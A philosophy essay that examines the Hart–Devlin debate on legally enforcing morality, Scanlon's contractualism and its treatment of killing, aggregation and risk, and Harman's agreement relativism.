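Devlin said that there must be as much individual freedom as the integrity of society allows, and that the law should punish only what lies beyond the limits of tolerance, not everything that most people dislike. He gave the example of conscientious objectors, whom Britain had tolerated even in wartime. He thought that legislators should be slow to act on new moral questions, because the next generation might not share the present one's indignation. He also thought that they should respect privacy as far as possible, at least where everyone involved consents, and that the criminal law should set a minimum standard and leave higher ideals to teaching and conscience.

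Devlin had also been cautious about homosexuality. In evidence to the Wolfenden Committee, quoted in The New York Review of Books, he doubted that punishment cured or deterred anyone and said he could not remember ever sending a man to prison in such a case. He suggested keeping the most serious offence while relaxing the law on lesser ones, and called this an illogical compromise of a very English kind. Wall writes in *Enforcing Morality* that Devlin personally favoured decriminalisation but insisted that society had the right to decide otherwise.

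These restraints would have spared many people, but they are considerations for legislators to balance, and none gives a dissenter a right. How much protection she gets depends mainly on how strongly other people feel. To find the limits of tolerance, Devlin asks what twelve ordinary people in a jury box would agree on after discussion. He says that deep and genuine disgust is a good sign that a practice has reached those limits. If people consider homosexuality calmly and really find it so abominable that its mere presence is an offence, he does not see how anyone can deny society "the right to eradicate it".

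### Hart's dilemma

Hart replied to Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963); Burra's course reader *HUL 360* (2018) includes extracts alongside Devlin's text. Hart granted that some shared morality is essential to any society. But he thought Devlin's view that immorality endangers society was either a factual claim without evidence or true only by an absurd definition.

As a factual claim, Devlin's argument needs evidence that private departures from sexual morality threaten a society's existence. Devlin offered only a remark that history shows the loosening of moral bonds is "often the first stage of disintegration". Hart said no reputable historian had maintained this about sexual morality, and compared it with the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He suspected Devlin was treating morality as a "seamless web", so that people who abandon one part are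 likely to abandon the rest. Hart saw no evidence that people who broke the sexual rules were more inclined to kill, steal or cheat.

If a society were identical to its morality at a given moment, any change in that morality would destroy the society by definition, and Devlin would need no evidence that it did. But on that definition, a new society would replace the old one every time people changed their minds about divorce. Hart thought a change in sexual morality was more like a peaceful constitutional amendment than the violent overthrow of a government.

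Devlin replied in a footnote when he republished the lecture in 1965. He denied claiming that every deviation from shared morality, or every subversive act, threatens society. He meant that both are *capable* of threatening it, so neither can be beyond the law in principle. He also denied equating a society with its morality. A game needs rules, he said, but players can change a rule without ending the game. If morality changes, Parliament can change the law to match.

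The footnote is a good answer to the charge that Devlin wanted to freeze morality in place, but it gives less support to his main argument, because almost anything can threaten a society in some circumstances. Strikes, religious revivals, emigration and new inventions have all done so. If this were enough to bring an activity within reach of the criminal law, immorality would be no different from any of these. The comparison with treason also looks weaker on this reading, since people who commit treason usually mean to bring the government down or to help someone who does, and two men who have sex in private usually have no such aim.

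### What would count as evidence

Hart returned to the factual claim in "Social Solidarity and the Enforcement of Morality" (University of Chicago Law Review, 1967) and considered how someone might support it. A historian could study societies that had broken up and ask whether their common morality had decayed first and whether the decay had caused the collapse. Hart doubted that findings about small or ancient societies would tell us much about large modern ones. As Cuypers notes, he drew here on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who distinguished societies whose members are held together by being alike from those whose members depend on one another's different work. A nonconformist is plainly a greater threat to the first kind of unity.

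Psychologists could look for evidence that people who give up sexual restraint lose self-control generally and become more violent or dishonest. They could also look for evidence that people with different moral codes become too hostile to each other to cooperate. Hart knew of no convincing evidence for either claim, and he pointed out that people with different codes might learn to tolerate one another instead.

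Parliament provided a partial test in the same year by legalising private sex between two consenting men over twenty-one in England and Wales. The change did not destroy English society, and same-sex couples have been able to marry there since 2014. Devlin could reply that he had never predicted a collapse and had expected the limits of tolerance to move. One country's experience shows that a society can survive giving up a rule that most of its members once held with real feeling, though it cannot refute a claim about what is merely possible.

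Devlin himself remarked that people once thought heresy "destructive of society" and denied heretics the right to practise their religion, whereas the modern Englishman regards another man's religion as a private affair. So by his own account, English society had already abandoned a uniformity that earlier generations considered essential. Someone who thinks sexual morality is different needs to explain why.

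### Disgust and conviction

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, attacked a different part of the argument in "Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals" (1966). He noticed that Devlin first uses public outrage only to show that a practice is serious enough for the law to consider, but by the end seems to treat it as a sufficient reason for punishment, without offering further evidence that the practice is dangerous.

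Dworkin agreed with Devlin that the community's morality matters to legislators, but he objected to what Devlin counted as a community's morality. Suppose a man says homosexuality is wrong. If his only reason is that it makes him sick, he is reporting a reaction. If he says that homosexuals are physically weak, he is relying on a false belief. If he says that everyone knows it is wrong, he is repeating what he has heard. If he condemns all homosexuals because they are not "real men", he may be expressing a prejudice. Dworkin thought a moral conviction needs a different kind of reason, which its holder must apply consistently to other cases, so a legislator who finds only disgust and prejudice has not yet found a moral consensus to enforce.

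This would protect dissenters from much persecution, because popular hatred often fails the test, but not from a majority with sincere, consistent and mistaken principles. Many of the inquisitors who burned heretics had a worked-out theory that heresy was worse than murder because it led souls to eternal torment.

### Later defences and reassessments

In the mid-1960s, most criminal law theorists thought that Hart had clearly won his debate with Devlin. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, reports that when a journal marked the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book in 2013, well over half of the contributors thought Devlin had the better argument. Murphy (1999), in *Moral reasons and the limitation of liberty*, had already admitted, with some alarm, to growing more sympathetic to Devlin's attack on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to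 coerce people only to prevent harm to others.

Very little of this sympathy is for the claim about disintegration. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, expected most readers to conclude that nobody could salvage that claim or the analogy with treason. He took more seriously Devlin's argument that Hart could not explain how judges decide on sentences. Two people may commit equally deliberate murders, one to end the suffering of an invalid who asked to die and the other out of greed. Most judges would want to punish the greedy killer more severely. Devlin inferred that the law is concerned with wickedness as well as harm.

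Feinberg replied that an institution can have fair rules without having a moral purpose. People play football for exercise and entertainment, but a referee still distinguishes a deliberate foul from an accident. Similarly, the purpose of criminal law may be to prevent harm, while fairness requires judges to consider how much each offender is to blame. Feinberg's reply seems right, but even if it were wrong, Devlin's argument would not help against nonconformists, because it concerns how severely to punish people who have already done something harmful.

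Robert George, an American natural law theorist, offered a more sympathetic reading of Devlin in *Social Cohesion and the Legal Enforcement of Morality* (1990) and in later work. On his reading, Devlin feared that people would lose the valuable kind of unity that comes from living by common moral beliefs and become a collection of individuals who happen to share a territory, not that they would start killing each other. This avoids Hart's dilemma, because a society can lose such unity without ceasing to exist, and the claim that it would lose it need not be true by definition. But it also changes the argument from one about what a society needs to survive to one about what makes it good. George himself did not think that preserving unity was enough to justify enforcing a moral rule, and held that a state may do so only if the rule is true.

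Wall (2023), in *The Hart/Devlin Debate*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering a society whose shared morality supports slavery. If every society had an unqualified right to enforce its morality, this one would have the right to uphold slavery, an objection Wall calls "devastating". The example is especially damaging to Devlin because a woman who hides runaway slaves threatens the moral ideas of a slaveholding society far more directly than any private sexual act threatened those of England. If enough people followed her, that form of society would end. Wall therefore argues that anyone who wants the law to enforce morality must appeal to critical morality rather than to whatever a society accepts.

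Cane (2006), in *Taking Law Seriously*, thinks critics have treated Devlin unfairly on this point. Devlin never said majority opinion makes an act wrong. He appealed to the views of reasonable people, proposed principles to restrain legislators, and asked what lawmakers in a democracy should do when citizens disagree deeply about morals. The belief that lawmakers should defer to the community is itself a claim of critical morality, whether or not it is a good one. Wall finds the same idea in Devlin's later work, where lawmakers defer because their moral judgement carries no more authority than that of the people they govern.

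This is probably Devlin's best argument. It explains why a judge should hesitate to impose her private philosophy on everyone else. But a dissenter is also one of the citizens whose judgement is supposed to count equally, and he is asking only to run his own life. Even where deference is right, the argument for it no longer depends on holding society together.

### Why the case against murder does not carry over

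Devlin's opponents can accept that a society needs a common morality. According to Cuypers, Hart agreed with Devlin that a society would disintegrate without shared minimum rules about violence, honesty and property, but denied that this was true of the rest of its morality. This division is not arbitrary, because murder and nonconformity do not endanger other people in the same way.

If people may kill one another, even those who would rather live quietly have to arm themselves, and some will strike first. Letting people worship or have sex as they please creates no such pressure, because those who prefer the traditional ways can safely go on following them. The ban on killing is also useful to people who agree about nothing else, so a Catholic and an atheist can both want it, whereas a ban on heresy is useful only to people on one side of the argument.

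Hart's view that punishment stops rule-breakers from exploiting people who obey the rules suggests another difference between rebels and nonconformists. A murderer enjoys the safety that his neighbours' restraint gives him while denying it to his victim. A man who sleeps with another man takes no such advantage of the married couple next door. They may feel that he has escaped a restriction they accept, but they would be no safer if he accepted it too.

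The importance of a shared morality does not show that criminal law is the way to keep it. Devlin himself named teaching as the other means, and Hart doubted that people learn morality best through fear of punishment. A church can preach against divorce, and parents can bring up their children in the faith, without sending anyone to prison. But a society cannot wait for teaching to succeed before it bans killing, because a single unpersuaded person can kill someone in the meantime.

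A stability-based justification still doesn't fully protect dissenters, because other people's hatred of them sometimes endangers public order. If most families in a town will riot unless the magistrates drive out a small sect that has harmed no one, the magistrates could keep the peace by expelling the sect, much as McCloskey's sheriff could by hanging an innocent man. They may do better in the long run to arrest the rioters, since a mob that has won once will probably try again, and other minorities will begin to arm. But if the sect is a single household, and no other family in town fears the same treatment, expelling it may be the easiest way to keep order. The magistrates would see what was wrong with this only if they cared about the household for its own sake.

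## Contractualism: rules that no one could reasonably reject

Contractualists start by caring about the household, as the magistrates did not. They think the town must be able to justify its rules to the people it wants to expel as well as to the families who want them gone. Like contractarians, they look for rules that everyone could accept, but they do not let people get better terms by being strong or useful.

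### Rawls and the veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society's main institutions if they were behind a "veil of ignorance" and didn't know their own class, talents, strength, religion or plans. He called this imagined situation the original position. Each person tries to do as well as possible for himself, but he might turn out to be anyone, so he has to consider how the principles would affect everyone.

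A man who knows he is strong may propose something like Buchanan's slave contract, but he would refuse it if he did not know whether he would be the master or the slave. Rawls thought people behind the veil of ignorance would insist on equal basic liberties, including freedom from assault and freedom of conscience, which would protect heretics. Rawls also refused to let threat advantage decide the terms, and nobody behind the veil can make a threat because nobody knows whether he is the raider or the farmer.

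A real raider may ask why he should choose as if he did not know his own strength. Rawls would reply that nobody deserves to be born strong, so it would be unfair to let strength decide what people owe one another. Unlike Gauthier, Rawls was trying to work out what fairness requires, not to persuade people who do not care about it.

Rawls simplified his problem by assuming a closed society, which people enter only by birth and leave only by death. He thought people in the original position would also accept certain "natural duties", including a duty not to injure others, and that we owe these duties to people generally, including foreigners with whom we share no institutions. But if each person behind the veil thinks only of himself and knows that he belongs to this society, it is hard to see why he would insist on protecting anyone outside it.

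Rawls left relations between societies to a separate agreement, which he described most fully in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Its parties represent whole peoples and do not know how large or powerful their own people is. He thought they would agree to respect human rights, avoid wars of aggression and limit what armies may do to civilians. This protects a foreign villager better than a treaty between unequal states would. However, Rawls allowed an exception in a "supreme emergency", and thought Britain could have justified bombing German cities early in the Second World War. A stateless person also has no people to represent her. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge proposed a single original position for everyone in the world, in which the parties would not know their nationality. That seems the natural step for a ban on killing, since people choose neither where they are born nor how strong they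 are.

The veil also turns a conflict between different people into one person's gamble. Suppose McCloskey's sheriff works in a town of 10,000, and the riot will kill 300. Someone who might be anybody in the town has a 3 per cent chance of dying in the riot, but only a 0.01 per cent chance of being the innocent man the sheriff frames. If he thinks only of himself, he will want the sheriff to frame the man. Rawls designed the original position for choosing institutions, not individual acts, and he thought people would not gamble with their basic liberties. But here both choices put their lives at risk, and framing the man is much safer. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, recalls that he questioned early on whether the veil adequately represents the idea of justifying principles to each person.

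### Scanlon's formula

The people in Scanlon's theory know who they are. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he says that an act is wrong if performing it "would be disallowed by any set of principles for the general regulation of behaviour ..." (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism).

Scanlon assumes that people are informed, so no one objects because of a mistake about what a principle would do, and unforced, so no one gives in because they are too weak to hold out for better terms. He also assumes that they all want to find principles that the others could not reasonably reject, so each has to consider other people's objections along with their own. A reasonable person with a small complaint will withdraw it on learning that every alternative would be much worse for somebody else.

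Scanlon tests rules by whether people could reasonably reject them, rather than whether they would accept them. Suikkanen's *Contractualism*, an introductory chapter, explains that self-sacrificing people might accept terrible terms to benefit others, but treating them that way would still be wrong. Scanlon's test answers Dimock's worry about people who bargain away their own interests out of sympathy for others.

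Scanlon now somewhat regrets calling his view "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality depends on an actual or imagined agreement. He thinks morality depends on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles. He can therefore accept Dworkin's point that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement.

### Testing a permission to kill

Suppose the walker proposes a principle that people may kill a stranger whenever they would gain by it. We can test this permission against a ban:

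1. Imagine how people in different positions would live under each principle.
2. Identify the potential victim's objections to the permission.
3. Identify the potential killer's objections to the ban.
4. Compare the strongest objection on each side.
5. If the objection to the permission is much stronger, the victim can reasonably reject it, and a killing that only such a principle would allow is wrong.

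If killing were permitted, the potential victim would lose the rest of his life. Even if nobody ever attacked him, he could not count on being safe, and Scanlon thinks everyone has a particularly strong reason to want that assurance. If killing is banned, the potential killer has to go without a silver cup, an inheritance or revenge. He cannot add that he especially enjoys killing, because Scanlon considers only "generic reasons", which people commonly have in a given position, and not individual tastes. The ban also protects him. His objection to the ban is far weaker than the victim's objection to permitting killing, so the victim can reasonably reject a principle that permits it.

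The method also applies to other harms, such as lying and stealing, which are wrong because people can reasonably reject principles that permit them (Cohen, 2015, *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism*).

A ban on killing that allowed no exceptions would also fail. A woman who can survive an attack only by killing her attacker can object that such a ban requires her to die. The attacker can object that an exception for self-defence would let her kill him. Their losses are equally great, but he can avoid his by not attacking. Scanlon gives the same kind of reason for holding people to their promises, since anyone who does not want the burden can refrain from promising. If the woman could escape by closing a door, the attacker would have a good objection to a principle that let her kill him anyway. The case is harder if someone has secretly drugged the attacker into a rage, because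 he had no real choice about attacking.

Other exceptions need similar comparisons. A dying patient in great pain may object to a ban that stops a doctor from helping her to die, while other patients may object to lifting the ban because they fear that relatives will press them to ask for death. Scanlon says that moral principles are often only schemas. They specify what is normally a conclusive reason and what kind of consideration could override it, but leave people to judge when that consideration is strong enough. Schemas match people's thinking about killing more closely than a simple commandment does, but they make the theory's verdicts less definite.

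Scanlon disagrees with Anscombe about the importance of intention. In one of his examples, discussed in the encyclopedia entry, a patient is dying in great pain and wants the only drug that will relieve it, although it will also kill her. Scanlon thinks that if the doctor may give it to her, he may do so even if he hopes to inherit her money. That motive reflects badly on him but doesn't make the act wrong. Scanlon therefore needs another way to explain why an army may sometimes bomb a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians will die, but may not kill the same number of civilians to frighten the rest. He can say that civilians could reasonably reject a principle that treated spreading fear as a justification for killing them.

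### Strangers, dissenters and secret victims

A foreigner has the same objection as anyone else to a principle that permits killing, whether or not an army or a treaty protects him. So does a bedridden man who can do nothing for his neighbours. They may gain nothing by sparing him, but he still has a reason to want to live, and anyone looking for principles he could not reasonably reject has to take that reason into account.

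Scanlon contrasts this view with those of Gauthier and the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. Gaus thinks every citizen must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a moral rule to having no rule on the matter. Scanlon points out that, on Gaus's view, a single person who thinks some others do not deserve help can defeat a requirement to help them. Gaus considers this the way to respect everybody, but Scanlon asks about respect for the people who need the help. Scanlon seems right, because a rule that must satisfy indifferent people by their own standards is likely to protect only those they already care about.

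Scanlon's method also applies to letting people die. He thinks it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if the sacrifice would be slight or moderate. So a stranger who finds an abandoned baby may not simply walk on, although Gauthier's proviso would allow it. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argues that the same reasoning supports a much more demanding duty, such as giving most of one's income to prevent deaths from poverty. A life is worth more than most people's savings, so Scanlon has to explain why the duty does not require this much. He answers that people also have strong reasons to want some control over their own lives, but allows that the duty may still be quite demanding.

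For Scanlon, a person who rejects the ban on murder is still bound by it if he could not *reasonably* reject it. The defendant in *Regina v Adebolajo* rejected the authority of English law. His religious cause motivated him to kill a passing soldier, but it was not an objection to the ban as strong as the soldier's wish to live.

A dissenter also keeps the ban's protection, even if he doesn't care about justifying himself. According to the encyclopedia entry, Scanlon holds that such people keep their basic rights, including the right "not to be hurt or killed". Others may refuse to trust him, befriend him or help with his projects, but Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau went too far in calling such people enemies or wild animals. Peaceful heretics have an even clearer claim to protection. Their neighbours may dislike living near them, but this is a much smaller burden than losing one's home or life.

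Secrecy makes no difference to the hermit's objection. Scanlon (2025) distinguishes killing from wrongs that depend partly on convention. People everywhere have reason to want privacy, but they need shared customs to settle questions such as whether one may read someone else's postcard. People have reason not to want to die whatever their customs, so the objection to being killed does not depend on whether others accept a ban, and killing would be wrong even in Hobbes's state of nature.

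The dying traveller in the night also has an objection, though she loses only an hour. She has reason to want control over the end of her life, and the stranger who smothers her has no comparably strong reason for doing so. Marquis had to explain how so small a loss could be a serious wrong, but Scanlon only has to compare her reasons with the stranger's.

Hooker's rule-consequentialism implies the same verdict about the hermit for different reasons. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, explains that contractualists' basic concern is how people's interests give them grounds to accept or reject principles, rather than how valuable an outcome is. For Scanlon, the hermit himself has an objection that the walker cannot answer.

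The walker may still ask why he should care. Scanlon replies that we have good reason to want to live with other people on terms we can justify to them, a relationship he calls mutual recognition. Nicholas Southwood thinks this answer is not fundamental enough, but Scanlon does not see how anyone could give a more fundamental one. He describes claims about reasons as bedrock, though he suggests that "shifting sand" might be more accurate. His answer does not give the walker the selfish reason that Gauthier hoped to find.

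### Beings who cannot object

A newborn cannot reject a principle. Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, explains that Scanlon limits his theory to beings with "judgment-sensitive attitudes", such as beliefs and intentions, for which one can sensibly ask for reasons. We can sensibly justify ourselves only to such beings, so only they can be wronged in Scanlon's strict sense.

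Scanlon nevertheless includes infants, because they normally grow into people who can assess reasons and are not a separate kind of creature from adults. He also includes people whose disabilities will always prevent them from assessing reasons, because he thinks we have a strong reason to include anyone born to human beings. In both cases we can imagine a trustee who considers principles on their behalf. A baby's trustee would reject any principle that let people kill the baby for convenience, even if the baby had no relatives and nobody would ever find out.

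Trustees could also speak for animals. Scanlon admits this possibility but prefers to say that an animal's pain gives everyone a reason to prevent it. On this view, someone who tortures a dog acts wrongly in a broad sense but does not violate a duty to the dog.

Critics call this speciesism, an unjustified prejudice in favour of one's own species. If a permanently disabled human and a dog are equally unable to assess reasons, it is unclear why only the human gets a trustee. Scanlon denies the charge, but Elmore and Matthew Talbert both think he fails to rebut it. Talbert adds that Scanlon already treats ordinary adults as if they had trustees, because he asks what they could reasonably reject if they thought carefully, whatever they actually think. This makes trustees for infants seem less like a device invented to rescue the theory, but it also makes refusing trustees to animals harder to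 justify.

Elmore would base duties on the capacity for relationships. Dogs show affection, ask for walks and seem disappointed when their owners ignore them, and pigs could do much the same if people kept them as companions. But a person in a permanent coma has fewer of these capacities than a pig. Anyone who thinks we owe it to that person not to kill him needs another reason, and even a trustee speaking for that person would struggle to say what he still has reason to want.

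Scanlon still holds in his 2025 paper that contractualism covers only rational beings. He regards this as a sign that we stand in a different relationship with other animals, and says he has no theory of our wider duties to them. It is reasonable to use different theories for different parts of morality, but Scanlon's theory protects infants and severely disabled people mainly because they are human, and species membership has little to do with justifying oneself to anyone.

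### Whether "reasonable" already means "moral"

Scanlon might seem to assume what he is trying to explain. If a rejection is reasonable only when it is morally justified, we have to know what is wrong before we can use his formula. Adams (2001) quotes Scanlon's admission that reasonableness is "an idea with moral content" and that this "invites the charge of circularity".

Scanlon answers in 2025 that "reasonable" is not a moral word. A person who refuses to believe clear evidence is unreasonable without doing anything immoral. In his theory, a person can reasonably reject a principle if they have sufficient reason to, given how it would affect their own life and the similar reasons of everyone else. The hermit can therefore object that he would die, but not that killing him would be wrong or would violate his rights, because the theory is supposed to explain those claims.

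Scanlon accepts that counting everyone's reasons, and counting similar reasons equally, is a moral requirement. He does not think this makes the theory circular, because people can follow this requirement without knowing which acts are wrong. This is a good reply in the hermit's case, where one can compare a life with a cup without consulting any moral rule. But a slave owner who thinks his slaves' reasons count for less has already rejected the theory's starting point, and nothing in the formula will show him that he is mistaken.

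The comparisons are less clear in other cases. Scanlon admits that we are sometimes surer that an act is wrong than that there are sufficient reasons to reject a principle permitting it. In those cases, people may be judging the reasons sufficient because they already believe the act is wrong.

### A detour through principles

Even if Scanlon's explanation is not circular, it may be unnecessary. Colin McGinn objected that a baby's suffering explains why torturing it is wrong much better than the torturer's inability to justify a principle to others does. Simon Blackburn objected that if harm makes a principle rejectable, and its being rejectable makes the act wrong, we might as well say that the harm itself makes the act wrong.

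Contractualists reply that harm alone does not settle whether an act is wrong. The woman who kills in self-defence does her attacker as much harm as the walker does the hermit, but only the walker acts wrongly. To explain the difference, we have to consider what else was at stake and who could have avoided the loss. Similarly, in the encyclopedia entry's example, a torturer and a bolt of lightning may cause the same injuries, but only the torturer wrongs the victim, because he inflicts them without being able to justify doing so to her.

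In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit suggests a more modest version of the theory. If "wrong" meant "disallowed by principles that no one could reasonably reject", Scanlon's formula would be a tautology. Parfit thinks Scanlon should instead say that when such principles disallow an act, this helps to *make* it wrong in more familiar senses, so that the agent deserves blame and has reason to feel remorse. Scanlon had already conceded in 2004 that he should not have presented his theory as an account of what wrongness is.

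On this version, the explanation starts with the hermit's loss of his life. That loss gives him his objection to the principle, and the second step is to show that no reason on the other side outweighs it. In such a plain case, the second step adds little that most people did not already know. It adds more when several people's lives are at stake.

### Killing one to save many

In 1998, Scanlon compared objections one person at a time and did not let people add theirs together. He imagined an accident at a television station that leaves Jones suffering painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Each viewer would lose only fifteen minutes of enjoyment, so Jones has the strongest objection and the station must save him, however large the audience.

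This method has trouble when each person stands to lose the same thing. Suppose the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer can object that he will die if the lifeguard goes to the other rock, and these objections are equally strong, so it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. Scanlon tried to avoid this conclusion by saying that the extra people on one rock should break the tie, but Michael Otsuka replied that none of the five has an individual reason stronger than the lone swimmer's.

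In his 2025 paper, Scanlon says it was a mistake to compare one person's reason with only one other person's. The lone swimmer has to consider the reasons of all five before he rejects a principle that lets the lifeguard save them. His reason to live counterbalances one of theirs, but four remain against him, so his rejection would be unreasonable. A woman among the five, by contrast, can reasonably reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save only him. His reason to live counts against her, but the reason of another swimmer on her rock counterbalances it, so hers is sufficient. A lifeguard who saves the lone swimmer wrongs each of the five.

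Scanlon still does not let a group combine many small complaints into one large objection, because no single person has that objection. He also admits he has no general account of how many smaller harms would counterbalance a death. He now says that the viewers' enjoyment is not relevant to whether the station should help Jones, and that deciding what is relevant is broadly a moral question. This supports rescuing Jones, but it also strengthens the charge that the theory relies on moral judgments it cannot supply.

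Parfit thinks Scanlon misidentified the problem with utilitarianism. In Parfit's view, utilitarians go wrong by ignoring how benefits are distributed, not by counting how many people benefit. He imagines that Jack and a million other people will all die at 30, and that doctors can either give Jack another 40 years or give everyone, including Jack, another 5. Comparing people one at a time favours giving Jack the 40 years, which Parfit considers clearly wrong.

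Unlike the lifeguard, who lets someone die, a surgeon who takes a healthy patient's organs to save five others kills him. If five lives counterbalance one, the patient may seem unable to reasonably reject a principle that allows this. Scanlon replied to a similar problem of Parfit's, in which Grey could give up an organ, losing a few years of life but giving White many more. If White could demand the organ because he would benefit more from it, he could keep it only until somebody else would benefit still more. Everyone also has reason to want secure possession of their own body. These reasons are even stronger when the surgeon would kill the patient, since nobody could safely enter a hospital.

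An appeal to security settles the sheriff's case less easily, because the townspeople want to be safe from rioters as well as from the courts. The innocent man can object that the sheriff would be using his death as a tool, while the rioters are responsible for what they do. But a mother whose children will die in the riot also has a serious objection, and if numbers count, hundreds of people share it. Scanlon remarks that in such cases the reason to save lives is obvious, while the reason not to violate somebody's rights is much less clear. His revision makes rescue cases easier to explain but removes the simplest way to defend the innocent man.

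The theory gives clearer guidance on Dudley's lifeboat. Parker could reasonably reject a principle that let the others kill whoever was weakest, because drawing lots would have given everyone the same chance. It is less clear that anyone could reasonably reject a principle allowing a fair lottery when all four would probably die without one. Dudley's killing of Parker was therefore wrong under Scanlon's theory, but the theory does not clearly support Lord Coleridge's view that Dudley had a duty to die.

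### Small risks of death

Most people never have to choose whom to kill, but they regularly expose others to small risks. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, a careful driver kills a man, Bob, through no fault of her own. Bob had benefited from cars all his life, but those benefits don't make up for his death. If he may object to what actually happened to him, his complaint is stronger than anyone else's complaint about having to walk if driving were banned. Contractualists would then have to ban driving and almost every other useful activity, since each eventually kills somebody.

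Many contractualists therefore consider what people could object to *beforehand*. Before Bob knows his fate, he has a tiny chance of dying in an accident and a very good chance of benefiting from cars, so he could not reasonably reject driving. Suikkanen describes a case by Johann Frick that supports this approach. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If every child gets the second vaccine, about a thousand will probably die, but most parents would choose it for their own child.

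But the same reasoning can justify terrible policies. Suppose a government forces a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments for everyone else's benefit. In Suikkanen's illustration, each person has a 99.9 per cent chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 0.1 per cent chance of a harm worth −1,000. The expected value is 99.9 − 1, or 98.9, so everyone seems to have reason to accept the policy. For this reason, Scanlon originally thought people should be able to object to what actually happens to them, though he has since become more open to judging policies by people's prospects.

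Frick solves this by requiring a justification at every stage. Once the government has picked its victims, it has to force particular people into the laboratory, and by then their prospects are dreadful. Nobody has to do anything like this to the children who get the second vaccine. Frances Kamm's ambulance cases suggest a similar distinction. A city may let its ambulances speed, even though this will occasionally kill a pedestrian, if it saves many more patients. But most people think a driver who sees a pedestrian in the road must brake, even if the patients will die because of the delay.

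Comparing people's prospects can still give the wrong answer when some people know more than others about what will happen to them. Sophia Reibetanz imagines a hundred workers in a field with a hidden mine that will seriously injure one of them. Someone else can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each worker has only a 1 per cent chance of injury, so each one's expected loss is a tenth of the rescuer's. If we compare these prospects one by one, the rescuer is permitted to refuse, even though one of the workers is then certain to suffer a harm ten times worse than pneumonia.

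Risks are also harder to justify to people who do not share in the benefits. In another example from the entry, Jeb is an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and never flies, but lives under a flight path. He is killed by debris from a plane, and even beforehand he had nothing to gain from air travel. A contractualist can reply that Jeb benefits from a broader principle that lets people live by their own values, even when this puts others at some small risk. The same principle that asks him to accept the risk from planes lets him keep a horse that might bolt and hurt his neighbours. This reply works only if the risks are roughly fair. If city residents complained about the planes and the airline sent them all over the Amish farms instead, Jeb would have a much stronger objection.

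## Relativism: prohibitions that hold only within an agreement or a culture

Scanlon thinks the walker wronged the hermit even if the walker has no wish to justify himself to anyone. Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, doubted that people could have duties to which they were completely indifferent. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), he defended agreement relativism, the view that people's duties depend on what they have tacitly agreed. Harman meant agreements that people actually have, whereas Gauthier asked what rational bargainers would accept.

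Harman compares "wrong" with "large". A dog can be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without some comparison in mind. He thinks an act can likewise be wrong in relation to one agreement and not another.

In Harman's sense, people have an agreement when each of them intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. They need not have said or signed anything, so it doesn't matter that nobody remembers agreeing to give up killing. People remain parties to the agreement for as long as they have that intention. Harman's answer to why anyone should keep the agreement is that a person who really intends to do something is already motivated to do it.

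### Ortcutt and the contented killer

Harman's relativism covers only what he calls "inner judgments", which are judgments that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong *of* them to do it. A speaker who makes such a judgment implies that the person had reasons to comply, and endorses those reasons. Calling someone evil or an institution unjust carries no such implication about reasons, and Harman does not claim that these judgments are relative.

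Harman's best-known example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to honour members of the "family" and despise everyone else. His next job is to kill a bank manager called Bernard J. Ortcutt. Harman says that if we tried to convince him that he should not, our argument "would merely amuse him". Only practical difficulties, such as the risk of getting caught, would give him a reason to stop. Harman concludes that it would be "a misuse of language" to say that the man had a moral duty to spare Ortcutt or would be doing wrong by shooting him.

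Harman gives two similar cases. In one, intelligent visitors from space land on Earth, and the fact that an action would injure a human being gives them no reason to avoid it. In the other, a band of cannibals captures and eats the only survivor of a shipwreck. Harman thinks we would fight the visitors and might call the cannibals savages, but would not say that either group ought to have acted differently.

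The hardest case to accept is Hitler. Harman thinks it sounds too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. He denies that the size of the crime explains this, because we can naturally say that Stalin ought not to have killed millions if we picture him as an admirer might, dreading the deaths but convinced that the alternative was worse. Harman thinks Hitler's conduct showed that the considerations behind our judgment could not have moved him.

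This view is less shocking than it can be made to sound. Saying that the gangsters "ought not to go around killing people" could mean that we don't expect them to, that it is against their interests, that it is a terrible thing that they do, or that they act wrongly in doing it. Harman denies only the last. He accepts that the killer's *act* would be wrong, and that the police should hunt him down. He also calls Hitler evil and what Hitler did wrong. But he won't say that either man violated a moral duty that applied to him.

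### The argument from reasons

Harman's reasoning about the gangster has four steps:

1. If a person morally ought to do something, that person has a reason to do it.
2. A person's reasons come from his or her own goals, desires and intentions.
3. Sparing Ortcutt would serve none of the employee's goals, desires or intentions.
4. So it is not true that the employee morally ought to spare Ortcutt.

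Harman writes the moral "ought" as a relation between four things, Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*). This means roughly that, given considerations *C* and agent *A*'s motivating attitudes *M*, *D* is the act that the best reasons support for *A*. Speakers seldom mention *M*, because they assume that everyone in the conversation shares it. But they can, as when a spy says to the friend who has caught him, "As a citizen you ought to turn me in, but I hope you won't." Harman then proposes, as a hypothesis he cannot prove, that in ordinary moral judgments *M* consists of intentions to keep an agreement.

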